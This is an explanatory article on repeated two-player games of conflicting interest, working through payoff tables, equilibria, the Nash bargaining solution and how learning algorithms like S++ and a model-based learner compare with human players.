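# Comparing learning algorithms with human players in repeated two-player games of conflicting interest

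## Repeated games and why machines are compared with people in them

A repeated game is a game that the same two players play many times, each seeing what the other did in earlier rounds. Since the 1950s researchers have used such games to study cooperation between parties who can help or take advantage of each other. More recently, computer scientists have used them to compare learning algorithms with people. A participant plays about fifty rounds on a screen with another person or a program, and the researchers then ask whether the program earned as much as a person would have in its place. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) made an early comparison of this kind in *Learning in Repeated Games*. The question remains open, and in *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play with either another person or the language model GPT-5.2.

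### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a normal-form game, both players choose an action at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every pair of actions. The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of four games in the 2014 study. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues kept all payoffs between 0 and 1 and used the following table, which lists the row player's payoff first.

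| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| **Player defects** | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.20 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the partner does. If the partner cooperates, a player earns 1.00 by defecting and 0.60 by cooperating. If the partner defects, a player earns 0.20 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is therefore the best response to either action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, and mutual defection is the only one in a single round of this game.

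An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which triples their payoffs.

Researchers who compare players over many rounds also need to know what a player can secure alone and what two players could reasonably agree on. The maximin value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In this game it is 0.20, because a player who always defects never gets less and any amount of cooperation risks a lower payoff. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 0.40, so the product is 0.16. If the players instead take turns, one defecting while the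 other cooperates, each averages 0.50 and the product falls to 0.09. Lopsided deals also lower the product. If one player defects on a cooperating partner in every tenth round, the averages are 0.64 and 0.54 and the product is about 0.15. In *Cooperating with machines*, a follow-up to the 2014 study, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) defined mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, since the word "cooperate" has no obvious meaning in many other games.

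### What repetition changes

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, ran the first known experiment with this kind of game in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to play the equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who had just introduced the equilibrium concept, commented on a draft of the report that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round. In a series, a player can respond to a defection or reward cooperation in the next round.

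How much repetition helps cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game will end. If both know that it lasts exactly a hundred rounds, neither can be punished for defecting in the last one, so both should defect there. Play in round 99 then has no influence on round 100, so both should defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely play this way. In long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Still, the argument gives experimenters a good reason not to tell players when the game will end.

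With an uncertain ending, a threat can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p, and that the partner follows a strategy called Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates earns 0.60 per round for an expected 1/(1−p) rounds. A player who defects now earns 1.00 once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each later round pays 0.20. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1−p). Cooperation therefore pays at least as well as defection when

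0.60/(1−p) ≥ 1.00 + 0.20p/(1−p).

Multiplying both sides by (1−p) gives 0.60 ≥ 1.00 − 0.80p, and so

p ≥ (1.00 − 0.60)/(1.00 − 0.20) = 0.5.

Defecting later does not help, because a player who has cooperated so far faces the same comparison in every round. If the continuation probability is at least 0.5, two players who follow Grim are in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

A continuation probability of 0.5 is a low threshold, because it means a game of only two rounds on average. A game that averages fifty rounds has a continuation probability of 0.98, so in experiments of the length discussed here, the threat of permanent defection is far stronger than it needs to be.

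People cooperate more often when the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, but many still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. By their seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round where the threat could sustain cooperation, compared with 14 per cent where it could not.

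Part of the reason may be that the formula leaves out the payoff of a lone cooperator, which is zero here and matters to a player who is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect in every round, cooperation is worthwhile only when the continuation probability is at least 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found more cooperation in games that meet this stricter condition, but even there only 56 per cent of players cooperated in the first round.

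### Many equilibria and no single right strategy

Threats can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it. Under the theorem, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields a given pair of average payoffs if the players could produce that pair with some pattern of play, it gives each of them more than the maximin value, and the game is likely enough to continue.

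Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. In one, a player defects in every fourth round, expects the partner to cooperate in all four, and threatens permanent defection otherwise. The player averages 0.70 per round and the partner 0.45. The partner may resent the deal, but refusing it means getting 0.20 per round from then on, so accepting is a best response. The same arrangement with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, and so is constant mutual defection.

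An equilibrium strategy is a best response to one particular partner, and in a repeated game a player does not know which partner it has. The stakes are easy to work out for fifty rounds:

- With a partner who cooperates whatever happens, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation 30.
- With a partner who follows Grim, constant defection earns 10.8 points and constant cooperation again 30.
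- With a partner who always defects, constant defection earns 10 points and constant cooperation nothing.

The player can tell these partners apart only by watching how they respond, and some tests can sharply reduce the player's score. An opening defection would expose the unconditional cooperator, but it would also end all cooperation with Grim and lose the player up to 19 points.

Even a well-regarded strategy's reputation depends in large part on the opponents it faced. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. About twenty years later, other researchers ran a series of anniversary tournaments, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one closest to Axelrod's original, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

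### Why success at poker or in teamwork does not settle the matter

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game of conflicting interest in which both players can gain by cooperating, but each can also gain at the other's expense. Many of the best-known victories of machines over people came in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, explain that in a two-player zero-sum game whose rules favour neither side, a player with an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Even if the two players compute different equilibria, their strategies form an equilibrium together. This makes programming much easier, because the program can work out its strategy in advance without considering who its opponent is.

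The nearest thing to that guarantee in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the maximin value. A player who always defects gets at least 0.20 per round against any opponent, which is a third of what two cooperating players get.

Pluribus played six-player poker, where the guarantee no longer holds, and it beat elite professionals with a fixed strategy that did not adapt to them. So a program can do very well without the guarantee. But in poker, one player's winnings are the others' losses, so the players cannot gain as a group.

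The methods behind the poker programs also do poorly in these games. They minimise regret by shifting towards actions that would have earned more if the other players' moves had stayed the same. When Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games, three regret minimisers ranked 14th, 19th and 21st by average payoff over 100 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defection would have given a higher payoff in every round if the partner's past moves are held fixed, so the learner drifts towards defection. The calculation leaves out that the partner might have stopped cooperating in response.

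In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a seven-player board game in which players need allies and may betray them. They point out that an algorithm trained only in self-play, meaning practice against copies of itself, has no guarantee of playing well with people when cooperation matters, even with unlimited computing power. There may be countless workable conventions for cooperating, and people use few of them. DORA, an earlier program trained without any human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with anyone but copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues got much better results by keeping their own program close to a model of human play, and two versions of it had the highest average scores in a tournament with 62 people. However,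 they had a large archive of human games to learn from, while a learner facing an unfamiliar payoff table and partner can learn only from the rounds it plays.

At the other extreme, the players share a goal and, as *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) defines such games, receive the same reward. These games have their own coordination problem. A person's mistake helps the machine in a zero-sum game but hurts both players when they share a goal, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) illustrates, and it hurts most when the machine did not anticipate it.

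Self-play tends to produce rigid partners here. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies of a program have found one way of working together, neither has an incentive to try another. They trained a program in self-play across a huge number of kitchens in a cooking game, and it worked better with people than programs trained with many partners in a single kitchen did.

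That progress covers only half of what a player needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to discourage exploitation and also win over a partner who may be wary of being exploited. In the cooking game, a program can safely trust its partner completely because neither player can profit from the other's trust. A program that did the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma would earn nothing against a partner who defects.

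### The question in 2014

If no strategy is best against every partner, researchers have no perfect score against which to measure an algorithm. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues instead used a human baseline, which is what people achieve with the same partners in the same games. This was a demanding standard at the time because people still seemed clearly better than machines at reaching a compromise with a stranger, even though machines had already beaten them at chess and checkers.

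Slow learning had held up the comparison. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated that a participant can reasonably endure at most about 100 rounds, while many learning algorithms needed thousands even in the simplest games. To illustrate the gap, they paired each of eight algorithms with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Well past the hundredth round, five of the eight were still averaging between 0.40 and 0.45, no better than the 0.45 earned by choosing actions by coin toss. In an hour-long session with any of these five, a person would have faced little more than random behaviour, and the results would not have shown how well the algorithm plays once it has learned.

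A fair test therefore wasn't possible until algorithms could learn in the time a person is willing to play. By 2014 a few could. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues chose two of them, an older model-based reinforcement learner, which estimates how its partner responds and plays the best reply, and the newer S++, which learns which of several ready-made strategies to follow. They paired both with 58 people to compare the algorithms' performance with that of the people. They concluded that S++ had done at least as well as the people overall, and that "human supremacy over machines in social games is no longer a given".

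## Choosing the games

All the games in these studies reward cooperation, but they differ in what players must do to cooperate and what tempts them not to. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's game and Chaos, a game of their own design. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) also used the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, along with the Alternator Game and Endless. An algorithm that does well in one of these six games may do badly in another, so the results depend partly on which games are chosen.

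### Chicken

The name comes from a contest between two drivers who speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses the contest, and if neither swerves they crash. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner swerves | Partner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| **Player drives on** | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The best response is always the opposite of the partner's move. A single round therefore has two equilibria. In each, one player drives on and earns 1.00 while the other swerves and earns 0.33, so each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

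A player who always swerves gets at least 0.33. Driving on in some rounds lowers that guarantee, because those rounds end in a crash if the partner always drives on. The maximin value is therefore 0.33. If both players swerve, each gains 0.51 over this value and the product of the gains is 0.26. If they take turns exploiting each other, each averages (1.00 + 0.33)/2 = 0.665, and the product falls to 0.11. If one player always gives in, that player gains nothing and the product is zero. Mutual swerving gives the largest product, so it is the Nash bargaining solution.

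On paper, this solution is easier to sustain than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that a player drives on once, the partner responds by driving on for ever, and the player swerves from then on. With continuation probability p, swerving throughout pays at least as well when

0.84/(1−p) ≥ 1.00 + 0.33p/(1−p),

which gives p ≥ 0.16/0.67, or about 0.24. The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.5.

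The weak point is the assumption that the player who defected first will give in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliating does not lower the victim's payoff, because defection is the best response to a defector. In Chicken, a victim who retaliates gives up a certain payoff of 0.33 and gets zero for as long as the other player refuses to swerve.

Refusing to swerve can also earn a player more than cooperating. Over fifty rounds, mutual swerving earns each player 42 points. A player who always drives on earns the same if the partner also drives on for the first eight rounds, so that they crash, and then swerves in the remaining 42. If the partner gives in sooner, the stubborn player earns more. When both players expect the other to give in that soon, they keep crashing. Two copies of S++ behaved much like this. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report that both copies began by trying to bully each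 other, and that some pairs had still not settled on 0.84 points each per round after fifty rounds.

### Shapley's game and Chaos

Shapley's game is rock, paper, scissors with ties scored as losses. A player gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays a** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player plays b** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
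| **Player plays c** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because a player who has not won always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose each action with equal probability. Each then wins in three of the nine equally likely outcomes and averages 1/3, which is also the maximin value.

Players who take turns winning avoid ties and average 1/2. They can do this by swapping a and b between them every round. But the player whose turn it is to lose could win by choosing c instead, so each must trust the other to lose on purpose.

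The mathematician Lloyd Shapley discovered in 1964 that learners in some games may never settle down. For example, if two players always choose the best response to each other's previous action and start with the same action, both switch to the same new action every time, tie in every round and earn nothing. People do not settle easily in such games either. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two three-action games whose only equilibrium has players choosing at random. On average, they chose each action about as often as they would in equilibrium, but their choices went through strong cycles.

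In Shapley's game, the players can easily see what a fair deal would be. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues designed Chaos so that the right action is not obvious. Each player has three actions, and the payoffs follow no simple pattern and differ between players. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chaos has one equilibrium in a single round and three Pareto-optimal outcomes. But each player has to find a good compromise among nine pairs of uneven payoffs before trying to get the other to accept it.

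### The Alternator Game and Endless

Players can also take turns in the Alternator Game. They can do this in two ways, and the better one requires more trust. The tables below show the payoffs from Oudah and colleagues, divided by 100 to match the scale of the other games.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.35, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.40 |
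| **Player plays B** | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.30 |
| **Player plays C** | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A single round has two equilibria, A with Y and B with X. If the players alternate between them, each averages 0.525, and neither could gain in any round by choosing differently. Alternating between A with Z and C with X is the Nash bargaining solution and gives each player an average of 0.70. In each round of this rotation, one player gets 0.40 and the other gets 1.00. The player getting 0.40 could choose a different action and get 0.70, which would cut the partner's payoff to 0.35.

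In Endless, even the cooperative outcome is uneven.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67, 1.00 |
| **Player plays B** | 0.00, 0.33 | 1.00, 0.00 |

One of the two players always wants to switch. From A with X, the partner would switch to Y, the player would then switch to B, the partner would switch back to X, and the player would switch back to A. The maximin value is 0.33 for both, and the Nash bargaining solution is A with Y, which gives the player 0.67 and the partner 1.00.

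In the study by Oudah and colleagues, a person always had the smaller share and an algorithm the larger. The person could get 1.00 by switching to B, which left the algorithm with nothing. If the person did this every fourth round and the algorithm kept playing Y, both would average about 0.75. Many people might consider that fairer, but a researcher who defines mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution would count every fourth round as a failure to cooperate.

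The payoffs in Endless influenced what people thought of their partner's character. People exploited their partners most in this game, and rated them as more selfish and more vengeful than in the other three. Oudah and colleagues attribute the higher selfishness ratings to the payoffs, which favour the machine, and the higher vengefulness ratings to the machine's retaliation against people who exploited it.

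### A classification of 144 games

There is a complete list of games with two players and two actions each, usually called 2×2 games. It uses only each player's ranking of the four outcomes, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best, and excludes ties. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains the count. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players have 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times among the 576, which leaves 144 games. If it doesn't matter which player chooses the row, 78 remain, of which 12 are symmetric and 66 asymmetric.

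Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer listed the 78 games in the 1960s. In 2005, Robinson and Goforth arranged all 144 in a "periodic table" where neighbouring games differ by a swap of adjacent payoff ranks. Bruns's *From Tragedy to Win-win* (2018) explains that swapping the two lowest ranks for both players turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Swapping the two highest instead turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players but a lone cooperator gets the worst.

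Bruns groups the games into families by the payoff ranks the players get at equilibrium, or at the better equilibrium if one is better for both players.

| Family | Ranks at equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | 4, 4 | Stag Hunt |
| Biased | 4, 3 | Battle of the Sexes: a couple want to go out together but prefer different events |
| Second best | 3, 3 | Deadlock: a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation |
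| Unfair | 4, 2 | Chicken |
| Trap | 2, 2 or 3, 2, although another outcome is better for both | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Sad | 3, 2, and no outcome is better for both | Total Conflict, a zero-sum game |
| Cyclic | No equilibrium in fixed actions | Endless |

*TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses the classification to test language models, counts 108 games with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. Not all of the 144 are games of conflicting interest. In 36 of them, both players rank the same outcome highest, according to *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020).

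### How far a few games can represent the rest

Crandall and colleagues had algorithms play each other in all 144 games, but no person could play that many, since the full set would take 7,200 rounds at fifty rounds per game. For their studies with people, they chose five games from different parts of the classification, including some with several moves per round. Oudah and colleagues likewise looked for families with the most difficult conflicts. This is sensible because an algorithm that copes with several kinds of conflict is more likely to do well in an untested game than one that copes with a single kind.

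Tit for tat shows how testing an algorithm in only one kind of game can mislead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who copies the partner's last move does almost as well as possible against constant defection, earning 9.8 points in fifty rounds when the best response earns 10. In Chicken, a player who copies a partner who always drives on crashes 49 times and earns 0.33 points, when swerving would have earned 16.5. In Endless, copying has no clear meaning because the two players' actions do different things. Crandall and colleagues tested a generalised version of tit for tat and found that it succeeded in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not consistently across the 144 games. It ranked 11th of 25 algorithms by average payoff in games of 100 rounds and 22nd in games of 50,000.

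Oudah and colleagues used four varied games. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Endless come from three different families, while the Alternator Game has three actions and so is not one of the 144. None of the four is win-win, so they do not test whether an algorithm does badly in a game that should be easy. Oudah and colleagues describe their results as largely consistent across games, but they also found in statistical tests that the difference between their two learning algorithms, both in earnings and in how much people cooperated with them, varied with the game. Every participant played the games in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of a game from that of practice or fatigue.

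Adding games would help only if the number of participants grew too. The 96 people in that study played against eight versions of the algorithms, so only twelve people faced each version in any one game. With twice as many games and the same amount of play, that number would drop to six.

A second difficulty is that ranks leave out the size of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma paid 0.45 instead of 0.60, the ranks would stay the same, but players who took turns at defecting would average 0.50. Taking turns would then be the Nash bargaining solution, and players who always cooperated would fall short of it. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) found that a theoretical threshold for cooperation in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas predicted people's behaviour better when their opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm. So conclusions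 about people and machines can depend on the exact payoffs even within a single game.

What a sample covers also depends on how games are sorted. Allowing ties raises the count from 78 games to 726, while sorting by equilibria and best responses gives only 15 classes, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024). *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* groups games by a data-driven method and finds differences among win-win games that the payoff families do not show.

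The same counting method gives about 3.7 billion three-action games without ties, too many for a complete list. One alternative is to draw games at random. Crandall (2014) did this in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, which introduced S++. After testing algorithms in ten selected games, he ran tournaments in 50 random three-action games to check that the algorithms were not suited only to his selection. The same concern applies to the first comparison with people, which reused the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken from his paper with identical payoffs. But random games do little to separate good players from bad ones. In an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms in such games, the best average payoff was only 0.07 above the worst. An experiment with people would need a great many participants to detect differences that small.

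*TMGBench* points out that researchers have concentrated on a few symmetric games, although asymmetric games are far more numerous. One reason to prefer symmetric games is that both roles are equally good. In an asymmetric game, a program may earn more than a person because it has the better role, so a fair comparison must compare them in the same role. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play as column players against the programs, and they warn that this affects how to interpret the results in the game Chaos.

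Familiar games can give an advantage to people who have studied them. Nearly all the participants in 2014 were graduate students or postdocs, and some may have known the Prisoner's Dilemma and its standard strategies. A new game like Chaos removes that advantage, but it also tests how well people read a complicated table. People did not come closest to S++ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as they should have if familiarity had mattered most. When people played people and S++ played itself, S++ clearly outperformed people in both the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game, and Chaos, the newest. Its advantage was less clear in Chicken and Shapley's game, so a study limited to those two would have provided weaker evidence that S++ outperforms people.

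## Choosing a learner that models its partner

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested how quickly eight algorithms learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only three settled on a way of playing within 100 rounds. On average over 50 trials, S++ learned to cooperate with a copy of itself and reached a payoff of 0.60 per round. Fictitious play and the model-based reinforcement learner settled on mutual defection and earned 0.20 per round, less than the five slower algorithms, which were still playing almost randomly.

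The test therefore selected for speed rather than good results. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues kept the model-based learner despite its poor score because it quickly learns to play well with some other kinds of partners.

### Why the other learners were slow

Crandall and Goodrich (2011) describe settings for all five slow algorithms in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. These settings, which they chose for games of 300,000 rounds, explain much of the delay.

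- **Sarsa** estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and after every round it moves one estimate a small step towards what it has just experienced. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it has eight estimates, so each changes only about six times in fifty rounds, by roughly a tenth of the error each time.
- **M-Qubed** learns like Sarsa but starts with every estimate at the highest possible value, and it falls back on its maximin strategy if its losses mount. It keeps trying new courses of action until the estimates have come down to realistic levels, which by a rough calculation takes about 2,000 rounds.
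- **WoLF-PHC** holds a probability for each action and shifts it towards the action that seems to pay more, taking larger steps when it is losing. The largest step is 0.0002, so 100 rounds can change a probability by two percentage points at most.
- **Exp3** gives more weight to actions that have paid well and chooses actions roughly in proportion to their weights. Its steps are smaller the longer the game is expected to last, and at 300,000 rounds they are so small that its choices are still close to a coin toss after 100.
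- **The satisficing learner** repeats an action if the payoff meets its aspiration level, the average payoff it expects to reach. This level starts at 1.00 and falls so slowly that 0.60 does not become acceptable for more than 100 rounds.

Other settings would have made some of them faster. For most of his tests of shorter games, Crandall raised WoLF-PHC's largest step about a hundredfold. But learning faster would not be enough to make WoLF-PHC or Exp3 cooperate. In their usual versions, described in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, 2011), neither algorithm remembers the previous round and both count only immediate payoffs, so they cannot work out that defecting now may lose them the partner's cooperation later.

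### Fictitious play

Fictitious play counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays the best response to them. It learns fast because every round improves the estimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the estimate makes no difference because defection is always the best response.

That lowers the learner's payoff when its partner would have returned cooperation. In Crandall's example of twenty rounds against tit for tat, constant defection earns an average of 0.24 per round and constant cooperation earns 0.60. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues set fictitious play aside because it is too short-sighted to find profitable compromises in many games.

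### How the model-based learner chooses an action

The model-based learner also counts the partner's moves, but it counts them separately for each situation and plans ahead. In each round it does the following:

1. It identifies the current state, which is the pair of actions that the two players chose in the last round. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four such states and a three-action game has nine.
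2. It looks up how the partner has replied in that state and in the others, and turns the counts into probabilities. If the partner cooperated in six of the eight rounds that followed a certain pair of actions, the estimated probability of cooperation after that pair is 0.75.
3. It computes which action has the highest long-run value if the partner keeps to these probabilities.
4. It usually plays that action, but sometimes it picks an action at random in order to learn more.

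For the third step, write s for the state, a for the learner's action, b for the partner's reply and r(a,b) for the learner's payoff. The next state is simply the pair (a,b). The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a of the expected value of [r(a,b) + γV(a,b)],

where the expectation uses the estimated probabilities of b in state s. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the next round counts relative to the current one. It plays the same part in the arithmetic as the continuation probability did for Grim.

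The equation has V on both sides, so the learner solves it by value iteration. It starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, puts the guess into the right-hand side to get a better set of values on the left, and repeats with the new values until they stop changing.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues do not give the discount factor or the rate of random moves. Crandall specifies a learner of the same design with a discount factor of 0.95 and a probability of a random move in round t of 1/(10 + t/10). This probability falls from about 10 per cent at the start to about 7 per cent by round 50.

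The model-based method learns more from each round than Sarsa does, because it records the partner's reply and can then recompute the value of every state, whereas Sarsa adjusts a single estimate. It also needs to know only its own payoffs. The participants in the 2014 study saw both players' payoffs on the screen and could tell which outcomes the partner might welcome, but the learner had to infer everything about the partner from their moves.

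### An example with a partner who copies

Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner has seen enough rounds to estimate the partner's replies correctly. The partner's next move depends only on the learner's last one, so if the learner has just cooperated, it needs to compare only three courses of play.

| Plan | Learner's payoffs | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
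| Always cooperate | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, … | 0.60/(1 − 0.9) = 6.0 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 1.00, 0, 1.00, 0, … | 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 |
| Always defect | 1.00, 0.20, 0.20, … | 1 + 0.9 × 0.20/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8 |

The learner cooperates. The first pass of value iteration covers only one round and favours defection, which earns 1.00 against 0.60 for cooperation. The second pass covers two rounds and favours cooperating first and then defecting, which is worth 0.60 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.50, over defecting twice, which is worth 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 1.18. With further passes, the value converges to 6.0 if the learner cooperated in the last round and 5.4 if it defected. After defecting, the learner cooperates for one round with a payoff of zero to regain the partner's cooperation.

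A learner that cares less about the future stops cooperating. Steady cooperation is at least as good as alternation when

0.60/(1−γ) ≥ 1/(1−γ²).

Since 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), this simplifies to 0.60(1+γ) ≥ 1, so γ ≥ 2/3. This threshold is higher than the 0.5 for Grim because tit for tat forgives, so the learner can exploit it by defecting in every other round. The learner alternates between defecting and cooperating when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defects when γ is below 1/4.

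Tit for tat is what computer scientists call a leader strategy, which rewards and punishes so that the partner's best response produces the outcome the leader wants. The model-based learner is a follower, since it works out the best response to whatever the partner does. It follows bad leaders as readily as good ones, so in Chicken it gives in to a partner who always drives on. Crandall found that several fixed or learning strategies could eventually average close to 1.00 against it in that game. The learner also takes advantage of partners who do not lead. Crandall and colleagues note that it quickly learns to defect in every round against a partner who always cooperates.

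### Why two copies end in mutual defection

When two followers play each other, neither gives the other a reason to cooperate. Early in the game, each has too little data to plan sensibly, and its moves depend little on what the other has just done. To each learner, the partner therefore seems to cooperate about equally often whatever the learner does.

The best reply to such a partner is always to defect. If the partner cooperates with probability q in every state, defection yields q + 0.20(1−q) in the current round and cooperation yields 0.60q, so defection is better by 0.20 + 0.20q. Cooperating now cannot raise later payoffs, because the partner's later moves are the same either way. Defection is therefore best for any discount factor.

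To keep cooperating, the learner must find a strong link between its own moves and the partner's replies. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and with a lower probability q after it has defected. During steady cooperation, a single defection gains 0.20 + 0.20p on average. It also lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round from p to q, which costs a learner that returns to cooperation 0.60(p−q), discounted by γ. The learner therefore keeps cooperating only if

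0.60γ(p−q) ≥ 0.20 + 0.20p.

For tit for tat, p is 1 and q is 0, which gives γ ≥ 2/3 again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner cooperates steadily with a partner who always returns cooperation only if that partner forgives at most 26 per cent of defections. With a partner who returns cooperation less than 59 per cent of the time, the learner will not cooperate steadily even if the partner punishes every defection. The learner is very unlikely to infer such a strong link between its own moves and its partner's from a few rounds of aimless play.

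Once both learners have settled on defection, the data they collect support that choice. If one cooperates at random, the other is almost certainly defecting and will probably defect in the next round too, so the cooperator records that cooperation did not help. With Crandall's rate of random moves, both would happen to cooperate in the same round in only about one in twelve fifty-round games. If both then go back to defecting, each records that the other responded to mutual cooperation by defecting.

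Crandall and Goodrich describe a related problem called action shadowing, in which an action that could lead to a very good outcome looks poor because its other outcomes are bad. Cooperation is such an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its payoff is zero whenever the partner defects.

The deeper problem is that the learner treats its partner as having fixed habits, but a partner who is also learning will change. The learner's estimates weight all past rounds equally. If a partner has defected ten times in a state and then starts to cooperate there, the estimated probability of cooperation takes ten more visits to reach one half, and a fifty-round game may not include that many.

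People who play with the learner can also model it. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023) calls a player's estimate of how the other will respond to each of its actions a "conjecture". In the game it analyses, a player who holds a correct conjecture and acts on it generally does better than at the Nash equilibrium. But the other player may then form a conjecture too, and both may keep revising their play in response to each other. A person who notices that the learner adapts could teach it to cooperate by playing tit for tat, or bully it in Chicken by refusing to swerve.

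### Random moves in front of a person

Without some exploration, the learner could miss a better way of playing, because it can find out how a partner responds to an action only by trying it. At the rate Crandall specifies, it picks about four actions at random in fifty rounds. In a two-action game, on average half of these are what it would have done anyway, so exploration changes about two moves over the fifty rounds.

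The damage from an accidental defection depends on the partner. If the learner is cooperating with tit for tat and defects once by chance, it earns 1.00 points in that round and zero in the next, instead of 0.60 in each, so it and its partner both lose 0.20 points. With Grim, an accidental defection in round 10 leaves the learner with at most 14.4 points for the whole game instead of 30. Even a learner that meant to cooperate throughout would defect by accident at least once in about seven games out of eight.

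People probably fall somewhere between these two partners. A person who is suddenly exploited after fifteen rounds of cooperation cannot know that the program defected at random. In their later experiments, Crandall and colleagues found that people who broke off an established pattern of cooperation almost always earned less as a result. Those people had chosen to defect, but a random defection looks the same to the partner.

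Random cooperation can mislead people too. If both players have been defecting for some time and the learner cooperates by chance, the person may take this as an offer and cooperate in the next round. The learner has usually returned to defecting by then, because its estimates still favour defection, and it earns 1.00 at the person's expense. The person then has good reason to ignore the next apparent offer.

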